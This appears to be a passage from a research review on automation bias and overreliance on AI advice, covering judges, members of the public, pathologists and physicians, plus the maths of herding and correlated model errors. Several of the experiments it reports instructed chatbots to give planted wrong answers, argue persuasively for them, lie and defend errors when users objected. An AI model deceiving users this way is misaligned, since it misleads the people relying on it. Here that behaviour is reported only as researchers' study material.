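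Judges already had tools for keeping awards consistent. Those handling employment cases used a spreadsheet that suggested compensation for unfair dismissal based on the employee's age and length of service. Judges had also written a national reference guide for bodily injury. Around 2008 to 2010, some court presidents did not want lawyers to see that guide because they feared that people would blame judges for departing from it. This is a different reason to conform from the one Garapon gives. A judge with no particular faith in the average may still follow it because the lawyers know it too and will expect an explanation for any other award. Private companies now sell the averages to law firms and insurers, so judges can no longer keep them to themselves.

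The trial had only four volunteers and a poor tool, so it is hard to conclude much from it. It does suggest that judges won't follow software just because it is available, but it provides little evidence of what they would do with a good tool.

Hyde and colleagues describe a second trial, in which family judges in a large French city had access to a tool with statistics from about 10,000 decisions. The researchers interviewed five of the judges and observed their work. Neither trial compared the awards of judges who had the software with those of similar judges who did not, as a test of convergence would require.

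Studies from other countries differ on whether AI influences court decisions. Hyde and colleagues cite a study of a Dutch court by Kolkman and co-workers, which found that AI influenced judges' decisions. They also cite Angèle Christin's fieldwork in an American criminal court, where judges ignored risk scores and probation officers adjusted the information they entered until the software produced the score they thought right. Hyde and colleagues suggest that these findings may be compatible, because a judge who would refuse to copy a number can still shift their own estimate towards it.

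### How sensible people can herd

People can follow the herd without being lazy or afraid of standing out. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people who reason correctly can all end up copying the same mistake. The second group called this an information cascade.

Banerjee's example has 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Public opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favours A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, reasons that it cancels out their own information, and follows public opinion to A. Everyone after that does the same, leaving the better restaurant empty.

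The version with two equally likely answers is easy to calculate. People choose in turn. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, people go with their own signal.

The first person therefore follows their signal. The second does too, because if the two signals disagree, the evidence is balanced. The third person can work out both signals from the choices, and if both pointed to A, a private signal for B cancels only one. The remaining signal still makes A 70% likely, so the third person is right to choose A. The third would have chosen A with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from that choice, and they and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

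| Signals of the first two people | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone chooses the right answer |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone chooses the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 0.42 | The next two people start afresh |

Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that the group ends up locked onto the wrong answer is:

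0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. This makes early choices less informative and raises the figure to about 25%.

Joining a cascade makes sense for the individual, who is then right 84% of the time instead of 70%. The group is worse off, because the hundredth person may see 99 choices that contain no more information than the first two. This also makes cascades fragile. If the first two people start a wrong cascade, one more public signal as reliable as theirs is enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again.

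Courts fit this model only loosely. Each case has its own facts, and a judge who has read the file usually has much better information than a 70% signal. But as in the model, the software shows judges what colleagues decided without much of the reasoning. A judge who sees that 800 of 1,000 decisions went one way can't tell whether 1,000 judges thought about the question or a few did and the rest followed.

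### Copying one model

If everyone asks the same AI model instead of watching each other, nobody has to go first. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. They might vote independently, choose in sequence as above, or all copy a model that is right 90% of the time.

| How 101 people decide | Average person is right | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 70% of the time | 70% | About 0.001% |
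| In sequence, watching earlier choices | About 84% | About 16% |
| By copying one model | 90% | 10% |

Each person does best by copying the model, but the group's majority vote is far more accurate if people vote independently. Independent voters make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out, while people who copy the model all repeat its mistakes. Nine independent voters do slightly better than the model, with a wrong majority 9.9% of the time. With only three, the majority is wrong 22% of the time, and the group would do better to copy the model.

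Automation bias and effet moutonnier are separate. One person can defer to a tool that nobody else uses, and judges who read each other's rulings could converge without any software. When people share a model, the two occur together, because each user who defers to it also reaches conclusions closer to those of the other users.

How closely they are joined depends on the overreliance rate. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, and the 101 people accept all of its correct answers and each follow 70% of its wrong ones, independently of the others. When the model is wrong, about 71 people are wrong, so the majority still fails 10% of the time. If they each follow only 40% of its wrong answers, the majority is almost always right even when the model is wrong, and fails about 0.2% of the time overall. The average person's accuracy rises only from 93% to 96%, but the group makes about a fiftieth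 as many mistakes. This estimate is optimistic, since an error that fools one careful reader will probably fool others. Still, moderate improvements in checking may matter much more to a group than to any of its members.

Most decisions don't go to a vote, and shared errors then do harm in another way, by leaving a person who is wrongly rejected once with nowhere else to go. Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers, each of which uses AI to screen applications, and each system wrongly rejects such applicants 10% of the time. If the systems' mistakes are unrelated, all five reject the same good applicant once in 100,000 cases. If all five employers use the same model, and it gives them all the same answer about an applicant, this happens once in ten. An employer checking its own error rate wouldn't notice the difference, because the average number of wrong rejections is the same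 in both cases.

### Whether generative AI makes outputs alike

Several experiments from 2025 found a good deal of sameness, despite two things that should reduce it. People don't all ask a chatbot the same question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Working separately with ChatGPT, nine participants gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about their own cultures with and without AI suggestions.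 The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. This is closer to what the French lawyers feared, since the writing converged towards a norm from elsewhere.

Choosing a different chatbot may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, with settings that allowed for variety. The answers fell into two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

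A request for a metaphor or a toy has no wrong answer, so none of this is overreliance. The best evidence on errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

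If that pattern holds for newer models, asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer is a weaker check than it seems, and it may become weaker as the models improve. The study measured only models, so it does not show how often users accept the shared errors and base decisions on them.

Some of the sameness comes from how people set the tools up. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that short stories written with AI plot ideas resembled each other more than stories written without them. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, modified that experiment so that the plot ideas came from ten AI "personas" with different cultural backgrounds, thinking styles and tastes. The stories that people wrote from these ideas were as varied as those written without AI. Ideas from any single persona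 were still very similar to one another, so the variety came from using ten. A person alone with a chatbot has little reason to do this, because each story may be good and only someone who reads them all would see the resemblance.

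## Experiments with the general public

To find out how often members of the public accept wrong answers from AI, most researchers give participants questions to answer with help from an AI system secretly set to get some of them wrong. The better designs also include a group without AI, as Skitka's did.

### Reasoning puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave used this method to test their idea of cognitive surrender in three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong, as in the problem of the £100 coat. Each puzzle came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the rest. It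 added a short explanation to every answer.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

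The 79.8% figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because the planted errors were the answers that these puzzles tempt people to give anyway. People without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. Participants opened the chatbot on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it made no difference when they left it closed, it lowered their accuracy by 14.3 / 52.8, or about 27 percentage points, on the puzzles where they consulted it. They followed its wrong advice on about 80% of those, and would probably have got roughly two thirds of that 80% wrong without it.

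Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their average confidence rating was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without access. People who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Part of the increase was justified, since access raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. If we read the ratings as estimates of the share of correct answers, people without AI overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points and people with it by about 26.

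Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced how much trust they reported.

### How often the chatbot can be wrong before it does harm

These figures also show how bad a chatbot has to be before people are better off without it. If a share *e* of its answers is wrong, then:

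average accuracy with access = (1 − e) × 71.0% + e × 31.5%

This equals the unaided 45.8% when:

e = (71.0 − 45.8) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 25.2 / 39.5 ≈ 64%

Access to the chatbot helped on average in the experiment, where about half of its answers were wrong. It would still have helped with an error rate of up to nearly two thirds, if people had kept opening the chatbot and following its answers at the same rates. However, they might well stop using a chatbot that was wrong 60% of the time, if they noticed.

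Someone who copied every chatbot answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than people scored alone, so even blind copying was tolerable for the average participant. It was a bad policy for anyone who could solve the puzzles, but the fall to 31.5% means that some of them followed the chatbot too.

With a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 69%, although the chatbot alone would score 95%. Most of that gap comes from the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. People may have good reasons to solve a puzzle unaided, but at that error rate, ignoring the chatbot would lower their score far more than believing it too readily.

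### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, expecting them to rely on the chatbot more. The limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. But participants with the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (on 49.9% of puzzles versus 53.9%) and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). This counts somewhat against the idea that people defer mainly to save effort, which predicts more deference when time is short.

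The time limit did make people who rejected wrong advice less likely to answer correctly. In the pooled data from all three experiments, the share of wrong-advice cases in which participants overrode the chatbot and were right fell about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share in which they overrode it and were still wrong rose to 13.8%. Shaw and Nave scored timeouts as wrong answers, so some of these people may have run out of time.

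The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation helps. One group earned $0.20 and a $20 lottery ticket entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither bonus nor feedback. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, which gave the unaided score.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
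|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when it was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when it was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice overridden, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Break-even error rate | 69% | 47% |

People with a bonus and feedback overrode wrong advice more than twice as often as the other group, though they still followed it in most cases. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of all the chatbot's advice.

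The last row applies the break-even formula to each group. Wrong advice lowered motivated participants' scores by 18.7 points compared with working unaided, against 11.7 for the other group. Motivated participants resisted wrong advice more, but they lost more when they followed it because they did so much better alone. With about half of its answers wrong, the chatbot raised the unmotivated group's average accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6%, while the motivated group's barely changed, from 64.2% to 63.3%. When people are better at a task, an AI system doesn't have to be wrong as often before they would do better without it.

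The break-even points are rough, because each person solved only one puzzle unaided. Uncertainty in the unaided score alone means the motivated group's break-even point could be anywhere from 29% to 66%. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, since the same people received both.

### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied this choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language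 models often invent them. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost every question wrong.

Participants in the first experiment declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies and found a drop from 44% to 3%.

The remaining three experiments added financial incentives. Half of the participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. The table shows the results of the experiment with 843 people, in which a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. Wrong answers make up the remainder after the other two rows.

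| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. Of these, 30 came from a fall in "I don't know" responses and 17 from a fall in correct answers. Some participants therefore gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right without AI. Across the three experiments, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

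Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the averages in the table, people without AI would lose about $0.03 over the six questions and people with AI about $0.36, while anyone who declined all six would lose nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would make people decline to answer more often but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments confirmed this. In the one shown above, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, which was not a significant difference. Money reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the model from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It also improved their accuracy when they had AI, but did not come close to restoring their willingness to decline.

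In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries appear above search results. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% and correct answers from 27% to 7%. People who ask a chatbot for help may already have decided to use its answer, but this experiment shows that an answer can have the same effect on people who never requested one.

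The sharp fall in "I don't know" answers could have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what people know at the time, and the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these had fair grounds for believing the answer on the screen, and a confidence of 76 out of 100 might have been about right. The marking may also have slightly favoured people without AI, because "a car" counted as a correct answer to a question about one character's vehicle, whereas the model named a specific car and got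 it wrong.

### Correcting an AI's suggestions

People at work often have to approve or correct a finished suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports its point about mental shortcuts with an experiment of this kind on 2,784 people. It reports that they were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which describes the experiment, gives less alarming results than that sentence suggests.

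Participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that the researchers had written but presented as the output of an AI system, and participants had to mark it as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. As expected, this group marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more of the real errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that took account of age, attitudes and other factors. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to leave errors alone to save work as weak.

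Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more figures that were right. Because the survey came first, the task could not have influenced the survey answers, as it could have in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Sceptics may still differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them more careful.

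A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the AI label caused. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. This suggests that participants missed many errors because they didn't understand the rules, and would have missed them whoever had suggested the figures.

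In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did between seeing an answer and accepting it, which none of the experiments above did. They logged the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of 77 participants, most of them students or graduates, who ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. A chatbot helped with each task, and the researchers had instructed it to introduce errors and defend them if anyone objected. They planted 11 errors for the article and 20 for the trip.

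In the trip-planning task, participants who kept many of the errors tended to paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and often edited the text afterwards. In the article and trip tasks, some of the more careful participants read the instructions before turning to the chatbot. A small group in the ranking task paused for a long time, raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error, and then accepted its answer anyway. Other experiments would miss this behaviour.

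The link between pasting and overreliance is partly a result of the scoring method. Liu and colleagues measured overreliance in the article and trip tasks by counting the planted errors in the finished text, and anyone who pastes whole paragraphs will copy more of these errors. Their software also sorted the logs into 154 groups of similar behaviour, only 18 of which were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. These patterns could help designers decide what to investigate, but they are too tentative to identify individuals who rely too much on a chatbot.

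### Learning how often the AI is wrong

If participants simply start out with too much faith in AI, they should lose some of it as its errors accumulate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the rest never did.

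The experiment with 420 students had the most demanding final test. The AI adviser argued against a correct answer that the student had given with, on average, 95% confidence. Some students received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
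| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Students learned from the adviser's record only if someone told them what it was. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably protect them (the difference between 38% and 48% is within chance). An earlier experiment with 128 students, which used questions they were unsure about, gave the same result. Without feedback, 90% of students followed an adviser that had always been right and 89% followed one that had always been wrong. Yet in the survey afterwards, they rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one. Skitka's students similarly estimated the aid's accuracy sensibly but still followed its errors.

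Feedback has a drawback. Students who had seen the adviser proved right four times were the most likely to believe its false answer on the fifth question (top row of the table). Jones and colleagues emphasise that trust in the AI starts high and falls with evidence of error, but the jump from 38% to 67% suggests that a confirmed good record can also raise trust.

These results help to explain Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Money alone had no effect in the emissions task and a modest effect in the film experiments, whereas feedback alone made a large difference here. Feedback was therefore probably a major reason that people in Shaw and Nave's experiment overrode wrong advice. Few people receive such feedback outside a laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career may not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good.

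Conversation also had a stronger effect than a hint. Overall, 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint, though both pointed to the same wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The military pilots described earlier preferred a human source, but they were choosing between information of known reliability, and nobody was arguing with them. An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to argue for a false answer, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

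People can also learn an AI tool's error rate by watching it work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then named the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants bought access at that price if it was no higher than their bid, so their best strategy was to bid the true maximum they would pay.

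Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants took the success rates at face value and expected to write a good prompt every time, the tool was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 to them. Lower bids are understandable, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and might get them wrong. But scaling all three values down to match the first bid gives $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15, so bids fell only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Participants undervalued the good tool more than the bad one, a form of underreliance that experiments with planted errors rarely detect.

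Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that was not significant. Users in this experiment took little notice of whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams, which may matter for generative AI because it can fail at simple tasks and succeed at hard ones.

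### Unusual error rates, low stakes and willing strangers

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than current ones are on similar questions. They were wrong about half of the time on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, on four of the seven emissions figures that counted towards the score, and almost always on the film questions. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to the puzzles only when given hidden instructions. High error rates are practical for experimenters, who would need 50 times as many questions to observe the same number of errors if the system were wrong 1% of the time instead of half of the time.

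The high error rates in these experiments make the total harm look larger than it would be in ordinary use. If people follow 80% of wrong answers whatever the error rate, a chatbot that is wrong half of the time misleads them on 40 out of 100 questions, and one that is wrong 2% of the time misleads them on fewer than two. But people might follow more than 80% of the wrong answers when a chatbot makes fewer errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts that people check less as a machine's record improves, and Jones's students were easiest to mislead after a run of correct advice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much harm an accurate chatbot does, and they may understate the share of its rare errors that people accept.

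Participants also had little to lose. The largest regular bonus for a correct answer was $0.20, and a wrong answer had no lasting consequences for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. In five of the ten studies that found automation bias, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise. In three others, experts did a realistic task from their own field, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The comparison covers few studies, and experts differ from crowdworkers in both knowledge and motivation, so it can't show which of the two protects experts from the bias.

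Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and separated scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but few measured the other two directly. In the film experiments, the researchers did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked the answer up. Without a record of checking, researchers cannot tell a participant who never doubted an answer from one who checked it badly, and the two would need different help.

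Blanchard and colleagues also found that studies of real AI advisers, such as a company's customer service chatbot, remain rare. In one experiment they describe, Bean and co-workers did not control when the AI made errors. Members of the public used a language model to identify the condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. They did no better than people who used their usual sources, and worse than the models did alone, often missing a right answer that the model had.

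## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors who review an AI system's answers have more of the knowledge needed to spot mistakes, and more experience of being held responsible for their decisions, than the students and crowdworkers in most experiments. Hospitals that use AI depend on this knowledge and experience, since they generally expect a professional to catch the system's errors.

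### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory runs certain genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If the true share is lower and the pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate this percentage by eye and often disagree.

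Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to judge 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images. On the others it made substantial errors, none of them planted by the researchers.

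AI help reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Participants first judged each sample without advice, so Rosbach and colleagues could count only the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. A judgement was correct if it put the sample on the right side of the 25% line, which determined whether the sample had enough tumour cells for sequencing. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 aided estimates (7%), and correct advice fixed a wrong one in another 29. The advice therefore led to more wrong judgements overall, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

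The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, so the rate among cases with wrong advice would be higher. But the advice probably didn't cause all 38 errors, because people whose estimates are typically off by 13 points will sometimes cross the 25% line on a second attempt even without advice. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

Time pressure did not make these errors more common, with 19 in each half of the data. The errors averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few, widely scattered cases, that gap could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied on the AI more when hurried. Across all the images, their average reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Shaw and Nave's time limit had no such effect on puzzle solvers.

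More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 on the same scale with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study has little data on beginners. The scale also combines reliance on good and bad advice, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may be ignoring some helpful advice.

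### Doctors who watched a classification fail

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would abandon a wrong AI classification if they could see the outcomes of their treatment decisions. They used Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, to recruit 241 people who said they worked as doctors, and analysed data from the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each treated 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary illness called Lyndsay syndrome. Labels that supposedly came from an AI system described half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

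The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded to the drug in the same way. The drug worked moderately well in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
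| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the typical doctor left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. Giving those patients the drug would have cured six or seven more of them. Doctors who considered the AI reliable, or who viewed AI favourably in general, did not follow the labels noticeably more than the rest.

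Doctors who followed the labels partly made them look correct, much as judges can make a court forecast look correct by following it. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover in the first experiment, but only about 14 of the others, because fewer of them got the drug. A doctor who just counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. This is a weaker excuse for missing the mistake in the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group recovered whatever the doctor did.

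The AI may have had little to do with the result. In an earlier study by the same team, internet volunteers made the same mistake with a classification that the researchers had not presented as coming from AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also gave participants no medical history, symptoms or familiar disease, so that prior knowledge could not affect their choices. The experiment therefore isolates how doctors learn from outcomes, which they did not do well. But it can't show whether a cardiologist would follow a wrong label on a heart patient, because the cardiologist could draw on knowledge that the experiment excluded.

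### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

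| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. This is a large effect, given that participants didn't have to read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT.

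The comparison group, though, received correct advice rather than no advice. Part of the gap may come from doctors who got no useful help on a hard case and would have been wrong on their own. The trial shows that the course did not enable doctors to make up for bad advice, but it can't show how much worse they did than they would have without AI. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and co-workers, systematically biased AI recommendations did lower clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

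*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received three recommendations with planted errors, but half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings presumably did not improve anyone's medical knowledge in 75 minutes, so some of the doctors who did not see them must have been able to do better on these cases if something had prompted them to look harder.

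### Too little reliance as well as too much

Experiments that plant errors in AI advice show how often doctors follow it when it is wrong, but can distract from how often they reject correct advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, an AI system that finds and cites supporting passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed their own.

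Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened to all 736 answers.

| | Doctor's first answer was right | Doctor's first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right | 473 cases: 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 171 cases: 110 corrected, 61 stayed wrong |
| CORA was wrong | 48 cases: 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong | 44 cases: all stayed wrong |

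Doctors changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones by following CORA's mistakes. That is only 2% of all the answers, but 35% of the 48 cases in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Far more often, in 61 cases, doctors kept a wrong answer when CORA had the right one. A doctor who copied all of CORA's answers would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors were.

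An older trial found the same tendency. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In later trials that *AI Consilium* summarises, AI improved doctors' work, but doctors with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

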